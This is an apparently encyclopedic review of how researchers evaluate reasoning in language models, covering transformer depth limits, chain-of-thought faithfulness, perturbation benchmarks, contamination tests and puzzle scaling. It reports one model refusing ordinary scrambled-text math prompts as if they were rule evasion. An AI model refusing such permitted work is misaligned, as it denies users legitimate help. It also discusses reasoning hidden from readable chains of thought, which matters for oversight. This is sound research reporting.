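# Interpreting and evaluating reasoning and agency in large foundation models

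## Reasoning, pattern matching and agents: the basic terms

Foundation models are large neural networks that developers train on broad collections of data and then adapt to many tasks. The most widely used are language models, which work by continuing a piece of text. Since 2024, companies have trained many of them to work through problems at length in writing before they answer. Companies now also run them as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Researchers who interpret and evaluate these models try to find out how a model arrived at a result, partly because the method it used affects whether its next result will also be right.

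A model's answer alone seldom shows how the model reached it. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) gives the example of asking which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A model could produce the same answer, "radon", in different ways. Its training data might have contained this question and its answer. It might have guessed from loose associations, since famous people mostly die between 60 and 90, only about thirty elements have atomic numbers in that range, and a guess among the familiar ones is sometimes right. Or it might have retrieved 86 and then used 86 to retrieve radon.

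### How a language model produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes this network design formally. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It maps each token to a vector (a list of numbers) that represents both the token and its position in the text, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

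Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between positions. For position i, the model computes a query vector, and for every position up to and including i, it computes a key vector and a value vector. The model weights each value by how well its key matches the query, and position i receives the weighted average. The feed-forward part then transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its output δ to the existing vector h, giving h + δ. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, call this running sum of layer outputs at a token the residual stream. An activation is the set of numbers the model holds at one layer and one position.

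After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses those scores to select the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The software appends the new token to the text and runs the model again to get the following one.

Chain of thought is the text that a model writes between the question and its final answer. For the Tesla question, it could be as short as "Tesla died aged 86; element 86 is radon". According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the technique dates from 2022, when researchers found that worked examples in the prompt, or just a request to think step by step, improved answers to simple logic and mathematics problems. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, write such text routinely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says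 the company trains them by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded attempts more likely, and that they learn to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. This description of their behaviour does not establish how closely the text matches the underlying computation.

An agent is a model that runs in a loop. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a program that fails a test. The scaffold, the software around the model, supplies the request, instructions and a list of tools. The model writes a command, and the scaffold runs it in the environment (the files, programs and websites the tools can reach). The scaffold then appends the output to the text, and the model uses it to write the next command. The loop ends when the model marks the job as finished or the budget runs out. The transcript is the full record of text, tool calls and tool results. Because the scaffold may also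 use ordinary software to guide the model and check its work, an agent's success depends on both the model and the scaffold, and evaluators have to do extra work to separate their contributions.

### Memorization, comprehension and reasoning

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) offers working definitions for the three routes to "radon". Memorization is the ability to reproduce a token sequence from training almost exactly, and it typically survives only small changes in wording. The paper's example is a multiple-choice question that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Someone who has never seen the term "appeal to ignorance" can hardly derive it, so a correct answer may just be retrieval.

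Comprehension, in their usage, means associations between tokens that hold up under paraphrase. In one test item, Sammy wants to go "where the people were", and the options include "populated areas", a race track and a desert. A model can choose the right answer just by associating "people" with "populated". This is a weaker sense of comprehension than the everyday one. Together with memorization, it covers most of what other researchers call pattern matching, which means reaching an answer by similarity to training examples without carrying out the steps the problem requires.

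Reasoning they define as a search. Starting from an input x, the model produces a series of intermediate states:

s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁)

At each stage, the previous state determines which operation f comes next. The process halts at the first state that satisfies a stopping condition, H(x, sₖ) = 1. Searching for a file in nested folders has this form, because the contents of one folder determine which to open next, and the number of folders to open isn't known in advance. A fixed recipe such as "apply f₂, then f₁, then f₃" does not have this form, however many steps it has.

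The Tesla question falls between these definitions. Answering it takes more than an association, since the model needs 86 before it can get to radon. But the two lookups come in a fixed order, and nothing found along the way changes what to do next or when to stop, so it involves no search on the formal definition. Many experiments on multi-step answers use questions like this one. Success on them is evidence that a model can chain steps together, but not that it can search.

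The labels also describe individual runs better than they describe questions. Nwadike and colleagues present a question about a flawed study of preschool education as one that a model cannot answer through memorization and comprehension. But a model trained on that question could answer it from memory, as their discussion of contamination (test questions appearing in training data) implies.

Not everyone defines reasoning as search. Quanta Magazine defines it more plainly as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from one another. This definition requires correct logic, which a search can lack, but it doesn't require a variable number of steps. Some researchers in robotics and agent design hold that reasoning also requires a world model, an internal simulation for trying out actions. Nwadike and colleagues argue that this view confuses the information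 a system has with the computation it performs, and they point to mathematics and logic puzzles, where a system can reason from explicit rules instead. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati doubts that the word "reasoning" fits current models at all.

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers who named a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" had assumed what they needed to prove, and he suggested "G0034" as a less misleading name. A definition based on states, transitions and stopping rules at least gives an experimenter something to look for.

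### What fits in one forward pass

The search definition matters because transformers are mathematically limited to a fixed number of dependent steps in each forward pass, no matter how hard the question is. Within a pass, each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, so information moves up the layers and forward along the text. It can return to the first layer only as a token that the model generates and then takes as input on the next pass.

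Some problems need more steps as they get longer. Imagine five cups with a ball under one of them, and a list of n instructions to swap two cups. A finite automaton, which has finitely many states and updates its current state with each symbol it reads, can track the ball. A theorem places transformers with a fixed number of layers and no written steps inside TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. The proof replaces each layer with a constant-depth block of such gates, so a fixed number of layers gives a fixed total depth. Under standard conjectures, TC⁰ does not include simulating every finite automaton or deciding whether a path connects two points in a directed graph.

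Writing intermediate tokens before answering raises the limit on what a transformer can compute, and *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows by how much.

| Tokens written before the answer, for input of length n | What a transformer can then compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Can simulate any finite automaton |
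| Any polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The proof has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard abstract computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token the transformer generates records one step of the machine. To get the symbol now under the machine's head, the transformer adds up all past head movements to compute the current position, finds the last time the head was there, and retrieves the symbol written then. The proof assumes idealized attention and a small change to how layers normalize their inputs.

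*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how much serial computation a model can do between one token and the next. It defines this as the longest chain of elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, without a readable intermediate step. Operations that can run in parallel count once, so adding up T numbers has a depth of only log₂ T. For Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models at full input length, the upper bound rises from 4,490 operations for the 1-billion-parameter version to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version, an increase of about 2.6 times for 27 times the parameters. One step of reasoning in the ordinary sense might take hundreds of these arithmetic operations.

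### What the limit leaves open

It is easy to read too much into the theorem, partly because it depends on conjectures. Mathematicians have proved that fixed-depth transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰, but as of August 2026, when Kolaitis and Sengupta published their survey, nobody had proved that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of all polynomial-time problems. Few researchers expect the two to be equal.

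A more practical limitation is that the theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length, while real inputs are finite. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that the depth needed to simulate automata and decide graph connectivity grows only with the logarithm of the input length. By their construction, 32 layers are enough to simulate an automaton on strings of up to 107 symbols and to decide connectivity in graphs of up to 128 points. With 80 layers, the limits rise to about 440,000 symbols and 2.1 billion points. A large model could therefore, in principle, track the cups through any list of swaps a person is likely to type, without writing out intermediate steps.

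"In principle" means that suitable weights exist, though training may never find them. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to answer, in one pass, questions that chain two, three or four facts (each link is a "hop"). The models could learn this, but the training data required grew exponentially with the number of hops, and the number of layers required grew linearly.

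Models also fail on problems well within the depth limit. Dozens of layers should be enough for two lookups, yet language models that have learned both facts often cannot combine them without writing out the intermediate step. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) suggests that this is because a model that learns "Russ's spouse is Hay" learns to produce Hay as an output, and the internal form that suits an output may not work as the input for looking up where Hay was born. If that's right, the failure comes from how the model stores facts, and the depth theorem doesn't explain it.

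Measured performance without a chain of thought has risen. Greenblatt wrote question templates for which always giving the most common answer would score under 5%, and found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions correctly, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. Gemini's reasoning can't be turned off, so Greenblatt used a workaround, with a small risk that some hidden reasoning still occurred. Part of Gemini's score came from filler text. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question raised its three-hop accuracy from 18% to 34%. The filler is fixed in advance and can't carry an intermediate result back to the first layer, so the extra positions presumably let the model do more computation in parallel.

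OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, went further. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani ran 24 homemade prompts at least 20 times each, with no reasoning tokens. One prompt asked the model to count the letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, then name the element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time. Its accuracy fell to 70% when the prompt identified Belgrade only as the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube, and to 20% when it also identified the Danube only as the longest river through Albert Einstein's birth city. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 30%, 0% and 0% on the three versions. The test is informal and has few prompts, but differences that large are unlikely to be noise.

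Astra also complicates the phrase "a set number of layers". Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, reported that part of the model is looped, meaning that the text passes through the same block of layers more than once. Raschka's note on the design gives the example of the open-weight model Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs 22 layers twice and so behaves like a 44-layer model. As Raschka points out, repeated layers add computation before each token, just as extra ordinary layers would, and the model can still write out its working. Kahn's article therefore overstates the effect of looping when it describes it as a method that leaves no readable chain of thought.

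If the number of loops is capped, the depth argument still applies, but to the larger total depth. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They found that depth in open-weight models mostly follows the layer count and has grown slowly. Designs that feed unreadable internal states back into the model throughout a long text could increase depth far more. Subramani suspects that looping helps out of proportion to the depth it adds, because a second pass gives the model another chance to look up facts stored in early layers. Nobody has publicly tested this on Astra.

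This weakens one step in Nwadike and colleagues' case for judging reasoning by its written traces. A single pass can't carry out a search of unlimited length, but it may carry out a short one, and the feasible length grows with each generation of models. The theorem shows that long computations must send information through the tokens, but it doesn't guarantee that the written words mean what they appear to mean. The tokens could in theory carry the information in a private code. William Merrill, who proved several of these results, told Quanta Magazine, "There's no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense."

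### Three kinds of evidence

Researchers who want to know how a model got to "radon" can draw on its behaviour, its written reasoning and its internal activations.

Behaviour means a model's answers and, for agents, its actions. An experimenter can reword the Tesla question or ask it about dozens of other people, and a model that had only stored the original item will fail. Anybody with access to the model can run such tests, but their weakness is that different processes can produce the same pattern of right and wrong answers.

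When a model writes out its reasoning, the experimenter can check whether 86 appears in the chain of thought, then change it to 79 and let the model continue. If the answer becomes gold, which is element 79, the model was using the number it had written. If the answer stays radon, the written text probably did not produce it. In a causal intervention like this one, the experimenter changes one part of a model's text or activations to see whether the answer changes as predicted. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated explanation matches the process behind the answer. Outside researchers have trouble running such tests on the reasoning models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic because these companies do not publish the raw chains of thought.

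Activations can provide evidence even when the model writes only its answer. A researcher can search the residual stream at a middle layer for a trace of 86, and can overwrite the activation there with one from a question about somebody who died at 79. Both steps require access to the model's weights, which most frontier companies keep private, so outside researchers mostly use smaller open models.

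## Changing familiar problems to tell reasoning from recall

A perturbation test alters a familiar problem in a controlled way and compares a model's accuracy on the original and altered versions. If both versions take the same steps to solve, a model that carries out those steps should do about equally well on each, while a model that has stored the original answer should do worse on the altered one.

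In a typical school problem, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and together they eat 35. The number left is 32 + 42 − 35 = 39. A researcher can turn this problem into a template by replacing the names, objects and numbers with variables. If the sisters start with x and y chocolates and eat z, the answer is x + y − z, and z can't exceed x + y. A program can then fill in the template thousands of times and compute the right answer each time.

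| Change | Altered problem | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Names and objects | Omar had 32 plums and his cousin had 42. They ate 35. | 39 |
| Numbers | Leah had 57 chocolates and her sister had 68. They ate 49. | 76 |
| Irrelevant detail | The original, plus "Six of the chocolates contained nuts." | 39 |
| Operation | Leah had 32 chocolates and her sister had 42. They bought 35 more. | 109 |

Changing the names and numbers does not change the solution steps. Adding the sentence about nuts doesn't either, but a model that has learned to use every number in a problem might subtract the 6 and answer 33. Replacing "ate" with "bought" changes the steps but little of the text, so a model that relies on how the problem looks will answer 39.

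A drop in accuracy can have causes other than recall. Bigger numbers make the arithmetic harder, an odd layout can be hard to read, and a small drop may be chance. Steady accuracy doesn't prove that a model is reasoning, either. A model that has seen many problems of the form x + y − z could learn that formula and apply it to new numbers. That takes more than memorization, but it isn't the kind of search that Nwadike and colleagues call reasoning.

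### GSM-Symbolic and its re-evaluation

The best-known test of this kind is GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2024. They started from GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that many developers used to compare models. They turned 100 of them into templates, generated 50 variants of each, and gave the 5,000 variants to 25 models. They reported lower accuracy on the variants than on the 100 originals and concluded that the models lacked genuine logical reasoning. In a separate experiment, they added one clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer, and accuracy fell by up to 65%.

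Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-ran the main comparison on 20 of the 25 models, all open-weight with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Their main criticism is statistical. The 5,000 variants are not independent, because a model that struggles with one template tends to fail many of its 50 versions. The baseline also has only 100 questions, so the standard error is 5 percentage points for a model that gets about half of them right.

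To allow for this, they fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression to each model's answers:

log-odds(correct) = a + b·V + u

Here V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant, and u adjusts separately for the difficulty of each template. A negative b means the variants are harder than their originals. They then drew 100 templates at random with replacement, refitted the regression, and repeated this 2,000 times to see how much b depended on which templates were in the set.

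Nineteen of the 20 models did worse on the variants, and scores fell by about 5 points on average. The drop was statistically significant for only eight models. After a correction for testing 20 models at once, it was significant for only one, Microsoft's phi-2, which fell from 60% to 40%. In the 2024 study, phi-2 had fallen by only about 12 points, which gives some idea of how noisy the measurement is.

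The drop may still be real. A test with 100 originals can easily miss a real 5-point drop in a single model, and drops in 19 of 20 models are a striking pattern. But the models all answered the same questions, so anything that made the variants slightly harder would tend to lower all their scores. One such factor, which Długosz and colleagues found, is that the numbers in the variants tend to be larger than in the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range of numbers did not increase significantly.

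To measure the effect, the re-evaluation gave each question a numerical load, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of its numbers:

γ = Σ log₁₀ n

Leah's problem has a load of about 4.7, and appending a zero to each of its three numbers would raise that to 7.7. When Długosz and colleagues added γ to the regression, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. An effect can lose significance without disappearing, so this shows only that larger numbers could account for part of the drop.

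They also varied the prompt format for these eight models. The original prompt contains eight solved examples, each starting "Let's think step by step". One alternative rewords the solutions, and another sets them out under the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution". Two more have the model write a Python function, which an interpreter then runs. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original problems to their variants for five of the models and four of the formats.

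| Model | Original prompt | Reworded | With headings | Simple Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | −20.3 | −8.0 | −17.0 | +3.6 |
| Gemma 2B | −7.0 | −10.1 | +2.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −7.9 | −5.5 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Mathstral 7B | −6.9 | −4.3 | −0.3 | +3.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | −7.6 | −4.4 | −2.8 | +7.1 |

For phi-2, the drop remains after both changes of wording but disappears when software does the arithmetic, which suggests that the model could work out what to calculate but often calculated it incorrectly. For Gemma 2B, Długosz and colleagues suggest that the headings help the model keep track of which number belongs to which object, but the evidence is thin. Compared with plain rewording, the headings raised accuracy on the variants only from 10.9% to 14.5%, while accuracy on the originals fell from 21% to 12%.

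Llama 3 8B seems to have had trouble with the new formats themselves. Its score on the original questions fell from 55% to 21% with the reworded examples, and it left many answers blank. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except patterns learned in training. Mirzadeh and colleagues had suggested this explanation, but the drops in these two models were among those that were no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

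The re-evaluation left out the irrelevant-clause experiment, so it has no bearing on the 65% figure. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) reports an experiment closer to the omitted one. A language model inserted irrelevant but plausible sentences into the same 100 problems, with up to five levels of distraction, and automatic checks rejected any version whose meaning had changed. The results below give more weight to answers on problems whose text changed more.

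| Model | Original problems | With irrelevant sentences |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.3% | 68.3% |
| Phi-4 mini | 72.3% | 72.9% |

Only GPT-4o mini lost much accuracy. The inserted sentences differed from those used in 2024, and sentences that pass a check for irrelevance may mislead a model less than ones written to look relevant. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that language models in general still lose most of their accuracy when an irrelevant sentence is added.

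### Familiar cues that lead to a wrong answer

In an old riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The usual explanation is that Friday is his horse's name. If he leaves on Monday instead, there is no trick, because Monday is three days after Friday. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) pairs 30 well-known riddles with near-copies like this one that have literal answers. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each answered every question ten times.

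The models answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly, but only 50.7% of the literal copies. About 91% of their errors on the copies came from treating the question as a trick question. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually answered the copies literally, but each of the other eight models treated more than a third of them as trick questions. A group of 100 adults showed the reverse pattern, answering 50.5% of the riddles and 80.5% of the copies correctly.

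Fascendini and colleagues also checked directly for memorization by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. Models were more likely to solve a riddle they could recite, and less likely to solve its literal copy. This is better evidence of recall than the difference in accuracy alone, because it connects both the success on the riddle and the failure on the copy to the same memorized text.

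A large limitation of the study is that none of the nine models used its extended reasoning mode. The prompt asked for one answer and a one-sentence explanation, so the experiment measured quick responses. A reasoning model that wrote out the days of the week might well notice that nothing needs explaining. The comparison with people is also uneven, because Fascendini and colleagues discarded trials in which a participant already knew the riddle, but the models had clearly seen many of the riddles.

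Text in the form of a riddle nearly always contains a trick, so it is reasonable for a model to expect one. Fascendini and colleagues reply that the models still fail to check whether the content calls for one. This slightly overstates the failure, since the models looked for a trick in 83% of the riddles and 50% of the copies, which shows that the content affected what they did, though not enough.

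Golsefid found a similar failure in arithmetic. All four models in the study nearly always pointed out when a problem lacked necessary information. But when a problem rested on an impossible premise, the three commercial models objected only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise calculated an answer. The prompt asked for a final number, which may have encouraged them to calculate one, but it didn't stop them from objecting to missing information.

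Multiple-choice questions can also be changed so that a model can't succeed just by recognizing the correct option. *None of the Others* (2025) proposes replacing that option with "None of the other answers", which then becomes correct. For example, if a question asks which element's atomic number matches Tesla's age at death, and the answer is radon, the altered version would list lead, gold, xenon and "None of the other answers". A model that had merely linked the question to "radon" would no longer find that option. "None of the other answers" is also usually wrong in ordinary exams, so a model that relies on association should avoid it and could score below chance.

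Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, tried this on 16 models. Accuracy fell by 10% to 93%, and several large models scored below chance. The drops were much smaller for models explicitly trained to reason, and model size did not reliably predict them. The drops were also larger on public questions than on a private set, as one would expect if the models had seen some of the public questions in training.

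It is less clear that the replacement forces a model to reason. A model that remembers "radon" can choose "none" from memory because radon isn't on the list. Conversely, a model that works out the answer might still avoid "none" because that option is rarely right. Scores below chance suggest this kind of avoidance, since random guessing would get about a quarter of four-option questions right.

### The same simple problem with different numbers

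Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, made four versions of this problem with numbers no larger than seven and gave each version to a range of models at least 30 times.

The best of the older models were GPT-4o, which was right 59% of the time on average, Claude 3 Opus (51%) and GPT-4 (48%). Accuracy varied widely between versions. GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another, although only the numbers had changed.

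This study has better controls than most perturbation tests. It also asks easier questions about the same family, with the same numbers, such as how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the original, M + 1, and also requires the model to recognize that Alice is a girl. Models that failed the original question did well on these, so their difficulty wasn't with small numbers, simple addition or Alice's sex. They seem to have had trouble adopting the brother's point of view, and the numbers affected whether they managed it.

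The study also found what looks like contamination. Nezhurina and colleagues published the problem in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the following month, solved nearly all versions of it but did much worse on a closely related problem about Alice and Bob that was not yet public. To test whether leaked examples could produce this pattern, the researchers trained the open model Llama 3.1 8B on instances of the original problem. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions, but it still failed the Alice-and-Bob problem. The experiment shows that leakage could explain Claude's result, though not that it did. It also shows that a model can pass a test with changed numbers after learning one narrow template.

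Reasoning models did better, but their scores often still varied between versions of the same problem. On a variant about friends, DeepSeek-R1 got 59% right, compared with 97% on MATH-500, a set of much harder competition problems. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied little and scored above 70%. OpenAI doesn't disclose its training data, so Nezhurina and colleagues couldn't rule out that these models had seen similar problems. They acknowledge that their problems are not very diverse, and it would be unwise to put much weight on any one model's score.

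### Competition problems in disguise

School arithmetic no longer challenges the strongest models, so later studies have altered harder problems. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, used problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. They left the mathematics alone and changed only the text, in 13 ways:

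- Three changes affect the words. One adds "not not" before numbers and adjectives, one swaps terms for their opposites, and one wraps terms in meaningless labels. The prompt defines the swaps and labels.
- Three mix in a second problem, alternating with the first by line, word or character.
- Three reverse the order of the sentences, the words, or the letters within each word.
- Four write the text into a grid, for instance in a zigzag, around the edge of a rectangle, or up and down successive columns.

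Where a change needs decoding, the prompt explains the rule. A person with pen and paper could undo any of them, if slowly.

GPT-5.4 lost 3% of accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Some smaller open models lost around half, and a few scored zero on the changes that split words into separate characters. The direction of the text also affected accuracy. On the 2024 problems, Gemini got 99% right when the text snaked back and forth along the rows of a grid and 65% when it ran up and down the columns.

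Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models of early 2026, lost 52%, about as much as the weakest open models, including one with 7 billion parameters. This loss is a poor measure of Claude's mathematical reasoning, because Golikov and colleagues found that it had refused to process most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, and they scored each refusal as a wrong answer. They suspect, but did not test, that safety training led the model to treat scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules, since people do disguise forbidden requests in this way.

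The open models' scores also need to be read with care. The models had to decode the text before they could start on the problem, and their tokens are mostly whole words or word fragments, which makes scrambled characters hard to handle. Golikov and colleagues also counted any response that reached the 32,000-token limit as a failure, so a model that decoded slowly and ran out of tokens would score the same as one that couldn't do the mathematics.

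Changing the numbers in a competition problem avoids the decoding step but can change the answer, and programs that calculate the right answer for new inputs are easy to get wrong. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest built on templates for 180 olympiad-level problems, in the style of GSM-Symbolic, each of which includes such a program. The paper reports that variants from these templates can systematically mislead models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro.

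The published example is a geometry problem whose answer depends on writing a length as an exact fraction. The program looks for that fraction only among denominators below 1,000. A triangle with sides of 101, 127 and 40 satisfies the stated constraints, but the exact denominator is then 2,141,085. Unless another check removes such cases, the program will mark a correct solution as wrong, and the model will look fragile because of a fault in the test.

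*RepoReasoner* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of evaluation to code. A model reads several files from a software project and predicts the value that a test expects. A language model then rewrites the inputs and outputs while keeping the program's logic. All seven models did worse on the rewritten versions. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of partial memorization, though unfamiliar values may also be harder to trace through a program.

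The newest models in these studies are from the first half of 2026, so none of the studies tested GPT-6 Astra or other models from later that year. Changing the text of a problem barely affected the best of these newest models when they could reason at length. The riddle study found weaknesses in models of the same generation, but with reasoning turned off. None of the studies gave both tests to the same model with reasoning on and off, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from the extra reasoning.

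### Detecting contamination

A perturbation test can suggest that a model saw a problem during training. When the training data are public, researchers can also check for this contamination directly by searching the data for the test questions. Most developers keep their data private, so outsiders use indirect methods. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) applied three of these methods to six models, using questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

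They first searched the web for the opening of each of 513 questions, and flagged a question if the results contained its exact correct answer and more than 30% of its eight-word sequences. This flagged 13.8% of the questions. Those questions are easy to find online and so might be in a training set, but the search doesn't show that any model remembers them.

For 100 further questions, Nwadike and colleagues compared the original wording with a paraphrase and with a version that described people and things indirectly instead of naming them. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions, though GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, scored 9 points higher on them than on the originals. Describing a person indirectly adds a step, because the model must first identify the person. A model can also have learned a fact but fail to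 retrieve it from a new direction. They mention the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" cannot produce "B is A". The drops may therefore come from inflexible knowledge rather than memorized questions.

In the last method, a model fills in missing parts of a question. Reddy M and Karmakar hid one of the wrong options, said which option was correct, and asked for the exact text of the hidden one. A model that has never seen the question has little basis for guessing that text, because a question has many possible wrong answers. On average, the models reproduced the hidden option word for word 14% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that they had seen some of the questions before, although some wrong options can be guessed, such as the missing number in a series.

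The paper's headline figure is much higher, with 72.5% of the questions counted as showing signs of memorization. But this includes answers that share only half their words with the hidden option, and cases where a model fills in one missing word of the question. Anyone can complete "Paris lies on which ____?" without having seen the exam. The paper compares the models with a random choice from the whole vocabulary, when the fair comparison is with a model that knows English and has not seen the test.

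One of their results looks like a processing error. DeepSeek-R1 never reproduced a missing word or option exactly, yet it had the highest rate of partial matches, and it answered only 29% of the four-option questions correctly. They interpret this as a distinctive form of memory. But guessing would score about 25%, and DeepSeek-R1 does well on much harder tests, which suggests that the scoring mishandled its responses.

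*Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) isolates memory more cleanly by giving a model a multiple-choice question in which all four options are identical copies of the correct answer. Nothing in the prompt favours one letter over another, so a model can choose the letter that was correct in the original question more often than chance only if it remembers the item. The experiment found no sign that memory of this kind explained the models' scores. The test detects only exact memory, though, so it would miss a model trained on the exam with its options shuffled.

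### Unfamiliar puzzles and the rules behind them

Researchers can also try to design problems that recall can't solve. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the computer scientist François Chollet introduced in 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one is little help with another. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark, in a configuration that used a very large amount of computation.

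A model can produce the correct grid without finding the intended rule. For example, if the intended rule is "keep the largest object" and the largest object in every example is blue, "keep the blue object" also fits the examples and may give the right answer on the new grid. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Melanie Mitchell and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute therefore asked models to state the rule as well as draw the grid. They used ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles, each based on one basic concept such as "inside" or "on top of".

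Given the grids as text, the best models matched people's accuracy, but the rules they stated relied on surface features more often than people's did. Given the grids as images, the models were much less accurate, but many of their stated rules were right and they failed in applying them. Accuracy alone would therefore overrate the models on text and underrate them on images. However, scoring the stated rules assumes that the models used them, and a model may produce the grid in some other way.

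## Making a problem longer to see where models fail

Researchers can make a problem longer while keeping its rules the same, rather than changing its numbers or wording. Someone who has learned long division can divide a twelve-digit number the same way as a four-digit one, although it takes longer and there are more chances to make a mistake. A model that has learned a general procedure should likewise be able to apply it to longer problems, while a model that relies on examples from training might fail at lengths those examples don't cover. Failures are hard to interpret, though, because a model that follows the right procedure but makes occasional mistakes will also fail once there are enough steps.

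### Four puzzles of adjustable size

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested models on four puzzles that could be made larger or smaller. They wanted problems that were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Models had done worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although human contestants had done better, which suggested that some of the 2024 problems were in the training data.

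| Puzzle | Rules | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space. A checker can slide forward or jump over one checker of the other colour | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n talent agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with a rival agent unless their own agent is there | 11 for three pairs, then roughly in proportion to n |
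| Blocks World | Rearrange two stacks of blocks into one stack in a given order, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly in proportion to n |

The researchers gave the puzzles to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off, and to DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens, and had to list every move. A simulator played the moves, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

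On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as or better than the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at about eight or nine disks.

On small puzzles, Claude often wrote a correct solution early in its chain of thought, then explored wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, the correct solution tended to come late, after several failed attempts. Past the point of collapse, the chains of thought contained no correct solutions.

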